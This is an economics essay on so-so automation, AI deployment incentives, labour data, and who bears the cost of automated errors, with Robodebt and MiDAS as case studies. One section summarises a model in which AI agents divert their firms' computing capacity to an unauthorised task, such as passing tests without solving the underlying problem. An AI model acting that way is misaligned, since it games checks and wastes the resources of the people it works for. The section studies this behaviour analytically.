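In the model, new tasks, such as maintaining the machines or doing work that nobody could afford before, always raise the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of US employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. A so-so technology can therefore leave employment unharmed if enough new tasks appear, but its cost savings will not create them.

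### Self-checkout

The standard example of so-so automation is the supermarket self-checkout. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) use it in *Rebalancing AI* because the kiosk takes over only part of the cashier's job. The customer does the scanning without pay. If scanning takes the customer as long as it took the cashier, the shop saves a wage without reducing the total amount of work.

Customers are also worse at checkout work than cashiers. In June 2026 the University of Leicester published results from 39 retailers with a combined turnover of €1 trillion. Store losses rose by 22% on average in the first year after self-checkout was introduced. Customers failed to scan an item in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, which cost the shop €2.50 each time. They picked the wrong product from the menu in about 0.2% of transactions, at €1.50 each. Customers left without paying for anything much more rarely, but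 this cost €88 each time.

These numbers help explain why the kiosks stayed. Missed scans cost between 2.5 and 12 cents per transaction on average, which equals 6 to 29 seconds of a cashier's time at €15 an hour. One customer in a thousand leaving without paying would add another 9 cents, or about 21 seconds. A kiosk that saves a minute or more of a cashier's time per customer saves enough in wages to cover these losses and part of the machine's cost.

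Some of the errors are theft, but nobody knows what share. The Grocer described the whole 22% as theft, whereas the retailers' estimates ranged from 6% to 80%. The same article reported that losses were 33% higher in stores with self-checkout than in stores without it, though other differences between the stores could explain part of the gap.

The losses can also fall with experience. When the screen prompts customers to check or rescan an item, they correct themselves more than 80% of the time. Convenience Store reported that the retailers' total losses were no higher in 2026 than in 2018, though The Grocer noted that losses at self-checkouts had grown as a share of sales. Both can be true if shops reduced their other losses.

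Even the saving on wages is smaller than it looks. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a paper on shop work, argues that self-checkout creates new forms of human intervention without reducing the need for it, because staff have to help when the machines cause trouble. IZA World of Labor's *Self-Checkout and Neo-Luddism* accepts that customers take longer per item than cashiers, but says they may spend less time queuing. It adds that competition between shops passes lower costs on to shoppers. A customer who queues for two minutes less and scans for one minute more is better off, so any assessment of self-checkout should include queuing time as well as scanning speed.

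Productivity statistics cannot settle the matter, because they count only paid hours. Moving work from a cashier to a customer raises a shop's measured output per hour even if the work takes just as long. Even so, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that labour productivity in American grocery stores fell in 10 of the 13 years from 1987 to 2000. It grew in most years from then until 2018 but remained well below that of retail as a whole. Grocers also changed what they sold and added services over those years, so the weak figures do not reflect self-checkout alone.

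### Workers who earn more than they could elsewhere

A firm compares the cost of the machine with the wage it pays. For the economy as a whole, the better comparison is with what the worker could produce in another job, which can differ a good deal from the wage.

Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $24 elsewhere, and a machine does the same work for $28. The firm saves $2 an hour by switching to the machine, but the worker loses $6 an hour by moving to the next job. The economy as a whole loses $4 an hour, because it spends $28 on the machine to free a worker whose next job is worth $24.

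*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2026), also by Acemoglu and Restrepo, estimates how often this happened in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They compared 500 groups of workers, defined by education, age, sex and ethnic background, across 49 industries. Firms tended to automate jobs that paid more than similar workers could get elsewhere. Within the affected groups, workers between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay lost the most. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this targeting cancelled 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation.

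The estimate depends on separating pay that reflects a worker's bargaining position from pay for skill that the data do not record. If part of the apparent premium was pay for skill, replacing those workers wasted less than the estimate implies. The data also predate language models, but the same incentive applies to them. A firm that picks AI projects by the salaries involved will target its highest-paid workers, whether or not their work is what AI does best.

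### Taxes on labour and on machines

Taxes can also encourage firms to save labour. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the United States taxed labour income at 25.5% to 33.5%. The effective tax rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reforms. More generous rules for writing off equipment costs accounted for about half of the fall since 2000.

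Suppose labour is taxed at 30%, so a worker keeps $70 of the $100 a firm pays for a job, and that $70 is just enough to make the work worthwhile. If the firm pays a 5% tax on the whole cost of a machine, it will prefer any machine that does the job for less than $95 before tax. It may therefore use $90 worth of equipment to avoid work that somebody would have done for $70.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, almost the reverse of the actual pattern. Moving to those rates would raise employment by 4%. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38% of consumption, because people who work more give up time they value.

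If the government could not change the existing taxes, the next best policy in their model would be a 10.15% tax on automation. Firms would then automate a task only if automation cut its cost by more than 10.15%. In the example of the firm with $100 million in costs, the tax would prevent automation in the 2% case but not in the 40% case. Acemoglu and Johnson recommend the simpler step of taxing spending on hiring and training people the same as spending on equipment and software.

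Critics dispute both the estimates and the remedy. ITIF, an American technology policy institute, argued in *How MIT's Work of the Future Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) that a similar report misjudged the relative taxes on labour and machinery, and warned that taxing machinery more heavily would hurt wages. The Tax Foundation objects in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* that the self-checkout example omits any useful work cashiers do once they no longer have to run a till. That is a fair criticism of the example but less so of the model, in which displaced workers can take up other tasks.

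Taxes probably matter less for AI than for factory equipment. They can change a firm's decision only when the person and the machine cost nearly the same, and no plausible tax change would close the gap between 50 cents of computing and $18 of wages in the worked example. Taxes could matter where the costs of review and errors offset most of that gap. Many firms also rent AI by the month or by usage, so a tax on equipment affects them only through the provider's prices.

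### Which savings managers can see

A lower wage bill shows up in the accounts within a month or two. The costs of worse work tend to appear later and in someone else's budget, so a manager can easily overlook them.

Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026) reports that the self-checkout study recommended, among other things, measuring self-checkout losses more rigorously and weighing them properly against the savings on labour. In stores with kiosks, more than half of transactions already went through them. This is some evidence that retailers installed the machines on a large scale without a good estimate of what the errors cost.

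Managers may also know that the work will suffer. In an MIT News article on the wage research, Dizikes (2026) gives the example of call-centre technology that makes a business less productive but more profitable because the business pays less in wages. Acemoglu told him that many managers might be happy to lose 1% of productivity if profits rose.

In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that this account of AI is wrong. Reorganising a business around AI is hard, he says, so firms do it only where the improvement is large enough to justify the trouble. He points to reports that coding assistants raised programmers' productivity by as much as 50%. He also sees no evidence that firms take a short-sighted view of their workers, and notes that hospitals kept hiring radiologists years after AI experts advised against training more of them.

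Gans's first point is persuasive for large projects but applies less well to a chatbot subscription, which a department can buy in an afternoon and use to avoid replacing someone who leaves. When adoption costs almost nothing, firms will also adopt tools that help only a little. His second point does not weaken the arguments about wages and taxes, since a firm with perfect foresight would still respond to both. The model predicts excessive automation even without short-sightedness, though short-sightedness would add to it.

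### A forecast from 2024 and a reply

Acemoglu used the same formula to predict how much AI would add to the American economy. His 2024 working paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied the following estimates:

1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy.
2. Using AI would be profitable in about 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. In those tasks AI would save roughly 30% of labour costs, going by experiments with early language models. Since labour is only about half of all costs, the total saving would be about 15%.

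These rounded figures give a gain of 0.046 × 0.15, or about 0.7%. Acemoglu's estimate was at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.06% a year.

The forecast was low partly because it excluded improvements to work that machines already do, though cheaper and better machinery drove much of the growth of the late nineteenth century. It also excluded useful new tasks and faster scientific research, because AI was not expected to transform science within ten years. And it assumed that the abilities of models from 2022 and 2023 were a guide to the whole decade. The last two assumptions now look wrong. AI systems have since proved major open theorems in mathematics, and the share of tasks that AI can do profitably can change.

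Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used Acemoglu's framework but allowed for models improving over time. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their professions, which took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or none, and paid double for work that expert graders rated highly. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. At that rate, a task would take less than half as long after ten years. Merali concluded that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade, roughly thirty times Acemoglu's figure.

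The faster work explains only part of the gap between the forecasts. If AI did 4.6% of the economy's work at no cost, the simple formula would give a gain of only 4.6%. A 20% gain requires AI to spread to much more of the economy, and an experiment on tasks chosen in advance cannot show whether it will.

The gains Merali found also came mostly from analysis and writing. AI raised earnings by 34 cents a minute on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, compared with $1.58 on the other tasks. The smaller gain could be due to chance. However, the participants had only a basic chatbot, and current agents can use such tools themselves.

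Merali found that models working alone produced steadily better output as the computing power used to train them increased. The quality of work that people did with the models, however, did not improve from one generation to the next. Merali suggests that people stopped once the work was good enough. A firm in that position can use a better model to finish work faster but not to raise its quality, so most of its potential gain is a reduction in paid time.

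### Output, jobs and pay in 2026

So-so automation on a national scale should produce slow productivity growth, fewer jobs in the affected occupations and a smaller share of income for workers. American data for 2026 partly fit this pattern.

- **Productivity.** The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years.
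- **Jobs.** The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.
- **Pay.** Wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

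None of these figures shows that AI was the cause. The productivity figure averages firms that use AI heavily with firms that barely use it, and a gain of the size Acemoglu predicted would be too small to see in it. Merali's 20% over a decade would mean about 1.8% a year, and productivity is not growing fast enough to suggest that AI is already adding that much, unless almost every other source of growth has stopped. But firms may need years to reorganise before the larger gains appear.

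The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs is the gap between actual employment and a projected trend, so it depends on the trend the researchers chose. The decline also began in spring 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared and before most firms could have reorganised around it. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could have had the same effect. The researchers name AI only as a possible cause. They do find that the gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, as one would expect whether firms were using AI to avoid new hires or were just being cautious.

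Labour's share of income was falling long before language models existed. Using a different measure, Acemoglu and colleagues found that it fell from 63% in 1980 to 56% in 2017 in private businesses outside farming. Automation may explain part of that decline, but the latest fall could be part of the same trend.

Better evidence comes from comparing occupations that AI affects to different degrees. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, review this research and find it divided. One American study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen substantially in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no comparable gap for experienced workers. Another found that those occupations are also the easiest to do from home, and that accounting for this weakens the link between AI and junior hiring. In Germany, researchers blamed the recession. A study of job advertisements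 in 110 economies found a relative decline in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but the decline was not significantly larger for junior posts.

### How employers say they choose

Rost and Stephany avoided some of these difficulties by asking employers directly. In the summer of 2026 they surveyed 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, mostly reaching chief executives and other senior managers. They asked each respondent to imagine that the firm had a lasting need for more capacity in work that entry-level employees normally do. About half, chosen at random, read that the work consisted of standardised tasks, such as data maintenance and simple research. The others read that it consisted of tasks requiring judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations.

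The managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring someone, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 3.2 for standardised tasks and about half a point lower for complex ones. This roughly fits the cost comparison, since standardised work is usually easier for the AI to do and for a person to check. The ratings also suggest that being junior does not in itself make a worker easy to replace, and that the kind of work matters a great deal.

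Nearly all the managers wanted a person to review what the AI produced. They rated the importance of review at 4.3 out of 5 even for standardised tasks, and slightly higher for complex ones. So these employers mostly have supervised AI in mind when they consider replacing a new hire. But a manager who says review is important may still give the reviewer too little time.

Before reading the scenario, the managers had also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years.

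| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level employees | Experienced employees |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want a larger number of experienced workers to supervise the AI. Most managers expected no change, but those who expected to hire fewer experienced workers outnumbered those who expected to hire more. The decline was smaller than for juniors. About one in eight of the firms contacted responded, and their answers record intentions rather than decisions. The scenario also concerned a new post, and managers may hesitate more before dismissing an existing employee.

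The Anthropic Economic Index reported in September 2025 that in 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface, the customer delegated a task to Claude instead of working through it with the model. In the ordinary chat application, the share was about half. These figures cover only one provider and are more than a year old, and firms that connect a model to their own software have usually already decided to automate something. The figures also do not show whether a person checked the results afterwards, so they set only an upper limit on unattended use among these customers.

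The German survey also points to a risk that neither the task-based model nor a per-task budget includes. People have traditionally learned a profession by doing its standardised work, the work managers are most willing to give to AI. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves their wages now but may later struggle to find experienced people who can tell when the AI is wrong. Each firm can hope to recruit such people from competitors that kept training them, but that will not work if every firm stops hiring juniors.

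## Who pays for the errors

A firm that stops training juniors leaves part of the cost to its competitors, and a firm can similarly leave the cost of its errors to other people. A customer may spend a day on the phone because of a wrong answer, or a claimant may lose a month's income, while the firm that ran the AI has to do little more than apologise. The checking threshold derived earlier counts the whole cost of an escaped error but, as Lijo notes, that cost often falls on somebody other than the person who chose how much to check.

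### The deployer's share

Let b be the deployer's share, the fraction of c that falls on the firm or agency running the system. Missing an error then costs the deployer bc instead of c, so the error rate below which it has no reason to check becomes

q† = κ/(bc − R)

In the earlier example, an error takes five minutes to find (κ) and ten to repair (R), and an escaped error causes a loss of 600 minutes (c). If the deployer bears the whole loss, its threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. If it bears only a tenth, the threshold rises to 5/50, or 10%, and it can profitably leave a system unchecked even if the system is wrong one time in ten.

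The table shows what a deployer would do with an AI that errs in 10% of tasks.

| Deployer's share | Checking threshold | Checking time | Escaped errors per 1,000 tasks | Deployer's cost per task | Everyone's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85% | 12.3 min | 8.5 | 18.3 min | 18.3 min |
| 50% | 1.7% | 8.8 min | 17 | 14.8 min | 20.0 min |
| 25% | 3.6% | 5.1 min | 36 | 11.1 min | 27.2 min |
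| 10% | 10% | none | 100 | 6.0 min | 60.0 min |

If the deployer with a 10% share checked for 12.3 minutes anyway, out of concern for the people affected, it would lose 13.8 minutes per task instead of 6.0. By not checking, it saves 7.8 minutes and makes other people lose about 49.

If its share falls below 2.5%, the deployer would not check even an AI that was wrong every time. Below about 1.7%, it would not repair an error that somebody had already pointed out, because the repair would take ten minutes and save the deployer less time than that.

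The worked example in dollars gives a similar result. If an escaped error does $1,000 of damage and the firm pays a tenth of that, its costs are the same as when an error cost $100 and the firm paid all of it.

| Cost per task | Person | Supervised AI | Unattended AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the firm | $20.00 | $6.35 | $4.50 |
| To everyone | $38.00 | $9.95 | $40.50 |

The firm chooses unattended AI, even though it is the most expensive option when everyone's losses are counted, more expensive than using no AI. Supervised AI would cost much less overall than having a person do the work, but the firm has no reason to pay for supervision.

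If nobody checks the AI's output, halving its error rate halves the number of errors that reach other people. A deployer that checks optimally would respond to the better model mostly by checking less, so outsiders would benefit less.

The deployer's share of the losses depends on how many victims notice the error, complain, win and recover what they lost. If a fifth of victims complain and half of those recover everything, the deployer's share is 10%. The share also rises when customers leave, which has led some firms to reverse course. It can be negative, as when an agency wrongly demands money from somebody and gains from the error until that person successfully challenges it.

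### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a budget measure in 2015 and closed in June 2020. It applied fixed rules, so it made different kinds of mistakes from a language model, but it is an unusually well-documented case of an agency saving labour at other people's expense. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) published 57 recommendations.

The Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported to it with the annual pay their employers had reported to the tax office.

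1. The department told the recipient to go online and explain the difference.
2. If the recipient did not respond, agreed with the employer's figure or failed to explain the difference, the system divided the reported pay evenly among the fortnights in the period under review.
3. If the average for any fortnight was more than the person could earn before losing benefit, the system treated the excess payment as a debt. It could add a 10% penalty.
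4. The department recovered the money from the person's current benefits or tax refund, or used debt collectors.

The averaging in the second step produced false debts. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for six months on benefits. If the employer's record covered the whole year, the system would assign A$1,000 of earnings to every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing.

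Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined each file and used legal powers to get information from employers. The Commission's report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, describes the aim of the new process as reducing, and preferably eliminating, human involvement at the department. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files for each earlier year. The scheme targeted 866,857 discrepancies over three years, more than fourteen times as many a year. Recipients now had to find proof of what they had earned up to five years before, so they did part of the work unpaid, as customers do at self-checkout.

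The larger number of cases also made errors more likely. The Commission thought that officers' earlier reviews had probably found most of the genuine overpayments, so the department was extending its search to cases where it was less likely to find any.

The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014, the department's own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. A person whose debt was wrong could still have owed a different amount. A pilot later suggested that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. This figure is lower because it is a share of all reviews, including those that did not use averaging.

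Recipients told the Commission that wrongful accusations had left them feeling vilified and worn down, and some had considered suicide. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme who had died by suicide. It was confident there had been other such deaths, though nobody could give a reliable number.

**The final cost.** The government expected to save billions but lost money.

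| Item | Amount (A$) |
|---|---|
| Savings in the budget, 2014–15 to 2021–22 | 4,772 million |
| Estimated savings delivered | 406 million |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 million |
| Net cost to the government | 565 million |
| Refunds to about 381,000 people | 746 million |
| Debts written off | 1,751 million |
| Settlement payments in 2022 | about 112 million |
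| Further compensation approved in June 2026 | 475 million |

The department spent about A$2.40 for every dollar the scheme saved, partly because the scheme saved much less labour than planned. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

The government is still paying for robodebt. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, along with A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The compensation, excluding legal and administration costs, raises the government's net cost to about A$1.04 billion. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, which makes the average payment about A$3,800. Some people will receive a fixed payment by March 2027, while those who asked for an individual assessment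 will wait until at least mid-2028.

The government's share of the cost was substantial, but it did not have to pay until long after it had made the decision. The officials who prepared the 2015 budget needed savings that year. Any refunds and settlements would come out of later budgets, probably managed by other officials. The Commission found that managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, and that briefings to the minister in 2016 left out staff concerns and system problems.

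The department also kept its share of the cost low by avoiding a general ruling. In February 2019, a recipient named Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. The department recalculated it five days later, and the government then tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. Correcting debts only for people who sue costs little if few people do, whereas a ruling against averaging would have applied to everyone.

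Robodebt was badly checked, but its basic method was also unlawful. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not comply with the law. Ministers also had a political interest in appearing tough on welfare recipients. The government might therefore have gone ahead even if it had expected to pay for the errors, so the small share it bore at the time explains only part of what happened.

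### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. The agency and its contractors began developing it in 2011. According to Justia's summary of a federal appeal court ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency wanted the software to automate as much of the claims process as possible.

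MiDAS followed decision trees that recorded fraud if a claimant did not return a questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers. Robodebt similarly applied averaging when a recipient did not respond. This saves a good deal of labour, because staff no longer have to find out why somebody did not answer. But people also fail to answer because they have moved house, misunderstood the letter or never received it.

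The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015 and that its error rate reached 93%. That rate does not apply to every fraud finding from the period. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, in a later review of about 28,000 fraud cases, the Michigan agency still reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year.

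The state took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some faced penalties of tens of thousands of dollars. The *Opinion and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described a system without human oversight that gave accused people little or no notice and often no chance to appeal. People who did not know they had been accused could not contest the accusation, which kept the agency's share of the cost low.

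The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and that autumn it said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. In April 2016, the state auditor concluded that the agency still needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). That December, Michigan Public (2016) quoted Congressman Sander Levin calling the use of a fully automated system for so long "completely reckless" and a violation of federal law.

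Compensation took much longer. Victims sued in 2015, and the case went twice to the state's highest court.

- In 2019, the court allowed the class action to proceed but limited it to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. This excluded many of the earliest victims.
- In July 2022, in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), it decided that victims could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution.

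The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October. That comes to $500 for each of the 40,000 people MiDAS wrongly accused, though only some of them were eligible and the state had also refunded money separately. According to the Ford School's account, eligible victims would get back more than the state had wrongly claimed from them, but they had waited nearly nine years. In the separate federal case, the appeal court ruled in 2023 that the agency's supervisors were not liable, because the victims had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

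Bridge Michigan reported that the agency had also awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. The system was about ten years old by then, so its errors were not the only reason to replace it.

### Would more information have helped?

Almost any check would have exposed error rates this high, even to an agency that had skipped checks because it believed its system was accurate. If 93% of a system's findings are wrong, a manager who examines three at random has a 99.97% chance of finding at least one error. An agency needs to audit hundreds of cases only if it wants to show that a system is very accurate.

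With the illustrative figures above, a deployer that knew its system was wrong 93% of the time would leave it unchecked only if it bore less than about 2.6% of the cost of the errors. The Australian department had done its own analysis before launch, so it cannot claim it did not know, although the use of averaging was hidden from Cabinet in the budget proposal. If managers in Michigan did not know how often MiDAS was wrong, the low cost of the errors to them would help explain why nobody checked.

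Language models have much lower error rates on many tasks, but that may make their errors harder to contest. Every victim of Robodebt's averaging could point to the same faulty rule, which made a class action possible. If an AI makes different mistakes in different cases, its victims may have no such shared fault to point to. If each must prove a separate mistake, fewer will sue, and the deployer will pay a smaller share of the cost of the errors.

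### Errors passed to colleagues

The same incentive can arise inside a firm. An employee who sends a colleague an unchecked AI draft saves time, and the colleague spends time finding and correcting the mistakes. The firm pays both employees, so it bears the full cost of the mistakes, while the employee who sent the draft may bear almost none of it.

Suppose the sender needs five minutes to check an AI draft and ten more to repair a mistake, while a mistake that gets through wastes an hour of a colleague's time. The firm would want the sender to check whenever the AI errs in more than 10% of drafts. But if the sender bears only a tenth of the colleague's loss, perhaps through damage to their reputation, passing on a mistake is equivalent to losing six minutes. The sender would then be better off passing on even a mistake they had already noticed than spending ten minutes repairing it.

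Most people would be embarrassed to pass an AI's errors on to a colleague, and the colleague can send the work back. But a manager who times each person separately may credit the AI with the time the sender saved and blame the colleague for being slow.

### When every firm shares the risk

Some errors can harm firms unconnected to the system that made them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines whether market prices would restrain AI agents that use a firm's resources for something its owner does not want. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, means behaviour such as passing a test without solving the problem it was meant to measure. Honest attempts that fail do not count, so Pinter's model covers cheating more than ordinary mistakes.

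In the model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and a "proxy score" from the unauthorised task. The firm's owner places no value on this score, which rises as the agent diverts more capacity, though each extra unit adds less. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot dictate how it uses the capacity.

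The firm then hires workers to use alongside whatever useful AI it gets. Two effects pull the agent in opposite directions:

- **Price discipline.** If agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms produce less and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Useful AI work is now scarcer and the labour it needs is cheaper, so each remaining unit of useful capacity earns more at the margin. This gives agents a reason to divert less.
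- **Shared risk.** Diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of the whole economy's output. The disaster reduces profits but leaves the proxy score untouched. As it becomes more likely, useful work loses value to the agent compared with the unauthorised task, so agents divert more.

Because the risk depends on what all agents do, the same economy can settle in different states. Pinter gives a numerical example in which a disaster destroys 99% of output and three outcomes are possible. His formulas imply roughly the following figures, with output measured against an economy with no diversion.

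| Share of capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Output before any disaster | Expected output after allowing for disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% | 17% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% | 1.5% |

The middle outcome is unstable because a small change in expectations would move the economy away from it, while the other two are stable. At 87% diversion, an extra unit of useful capacity adds about five times as much to output as it does at 3%, so price discipline is working. But people can expect to keep only about 2% of that added output, compared with 86% at 3% diversion, which more than cancels the larger gain in output.

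A small change in the agents' motives can remove the good outcome. In the example, agents put a weight of 0.023 on the proxy score. At any weight up to 0.020, an economy with no diversion is possible, so an agent can have the wrong goals without acting on them. Above about 0.027, only the high-diversion outcome remains.

A firm that deploys an agent bears the full loss when the agent wastes computing capacity, but hardly any of the extra risk that the agent creates for everyone. Each firm in the model is too small to affect the chance of disaster, so it ignores its own contribution. Pinter shows that, under certain conditions, firms therefore install too much AI, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off.

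Pinter finds that it does not necessarily help if every firm spends more on verifying what its agent does.

1. Agents divert less capacity, and firms produce more.
2. Firms want more workers, so wages rise.
3. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable at the margin.
4. Agents have more reason to divert capacity, which offsets part of the original improvement.

The firms still pay the full cost of the extra checking, so people can end up worse off. The result assumes that firms keep the same amount of AI. If they all moved a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification, diversion and the risk of disaster could fall without losing useful production. But a firm that did this alone would bear the cost and get almost none of the shared benefit.

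A tax on AI capacity can also have unexpected effects when industries depend on each other. In one of Pinter's examples, an economy combines software with consumer devices. Adding AI to the device industry increases diversion there but makes software relatively scarcer. Software prices rise, software agents do more useful work, and total diversion falls. A small tax on AI capacity improves welfare in one of the two industries and reduces it in the other.

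These results show how such effects could work but give little reason to think the bad outcome is near. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values. With their central estimates, the model produced only one outcome, with relatively little diversion and little effect from shared risk. This is weak evidence, since nobody has measured how much weight an AI agent gives to a proxy score, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory. Price discipline also requires an agent that gives weight to the firm's profit and accounts for how wages affect it. An agent trained only to pass tests would not respond to wages.

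### Making the deployer pay

The most direct remedy is to raise the deployer's share by law. Under strict liability, a deployer pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful. If every victim recovered the full cost, b would be 100% and the deployer would choose the amount of checking that is best for everyone. A regulator would not need to know how often the AI makes an error or how long the error takes to find.

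Liability for negligence is harder to apply, because a court has to decide how much checking was reasonable. In the example of the AI that errs in 10% of tasks, the right amount is about twelve minutes, but a court would rarely have the figures to work that out. If it accepted a one-minute check as reasonable care, the deployer would check for only one minute, and victims would bear the losses from the remaining errors.

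In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable in negligence after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

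The ruling makes it harder for a firm to disown what its chatbot tells customers, although other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision. Its effect on the airline's incentives depends on how many customers would file a claim over a few hundred dollars. If one in twenty did and won, the airline would bear only 5% of the cost of the chatbot's errors.

Courts could offset this by awarding victims more than they lost. If only one victim in ten recovers anything, damages of ten times the loss would make the deployer pay the equivalent of all ten losses. But large awards also attract false claims, and a court would have to estimate how many victims never came forward.

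The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, property damage or the loss of personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive will do much less about the errors in this section, because it does not cover purely financial losses, such as a false debt or a wrongly refused discount. It also mainly targets the company that makes a product, which is often not the firm that decides how much to check. An AI developer facing claims under the directive can make its model safer or raise its price, but it cannot easily make a customer's staff read the output.

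### When the deployer cannot pay

Strict liability also fails when the damage exceeds what the deployer owns. Suppose one escaped error in a thousand causes a $10 million loss and the rest do no harm, so that an escaped error costs $10,000 on average. A firm with $100,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is $100 per escaped error, or 1% of the average loss.

In the earlier worked example, the firm keeps its reviewer only if an escaped error costs it more than about $151. An escaped error costs this firm no more than that, so it would dismiss the reviewer even though the law made it fully liable. The problem is worse if errors arrive together, since the first few claims may use up all the money available to pay them.

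Insurance can solve this if the premium depends on whether the firm supervises its AI. With the figures above, unattended AI lets through 40 errors per 1,000 tasks and supervised AI lets through 4. A break-even insurer covering the full loss would charge $400 per task for unattended use and $40 for supervised use. The firm would then pay about $5.45 per task for review and repairs to save $360 in premiums.

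If an insurer cannot see which firms check their AI's work, it has to charge them all the same premium. Checking then saves a firm no money, so the firm may check less than it would without insurance. The insurer could make the firm pay part of each claim, but this works only up to the amount the firm can afford.

Where insurers exclude AI errors from their policies, the deployer bears the loss. A large firm then has a strong reason to check its AI or buy separate cover. If a small firm goes bankrupt and cannot pay, its victims bear the loss. Requiring deployers to carry insurance for dangerous uses would prevent that, though it could keep out small firms that have safe systems but lack the records to prove it.

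A government agency can usually pay for its errors, so bankruptcy does not weaken its incentive to avoid them. But taxpayers provide the money, and the officials who approved the system may lose nothing. Australia's compensation and Michigan's settlement helped some victims considerably, but they may not deter an official who needs savings this year and expects to have another job by the time a court rules.

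Full liability can also discourage useful services. In the earlier example of a person who would otherwise go without help, unattended AI costs $0.50 to run and causes an expected $4 of harm per task. A provider liable for that harm would need to charge about $4.50. Someone who valued the task at $10 would still benefit, because the provider would compensate them for any error. Someone who could not afford the fee would lose a free service that was worth using despite its mistakes.

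### Requiring a person to check

A government can instead require a person to review an automated system's decisions. This requirement has an obvious appeal after MiDAS, but the reviews may be a formality because the requirement does not change who pays for the errors.

The deployer in the earlier example, which bears 10% of the cost of errors and runs an AI that errs in 10% of tasks, would rather not check the output at all. If the law requires a person to approve every output but sets no standard for the review, the cheapest way to comply is to make the review as short as possible. A 30-second review finds about 10% of the errors, so around 90 errors per 1,000 tasks go undetected. If the deployer bore the whole cost, only 8.5 per 1,000 would go undetected.

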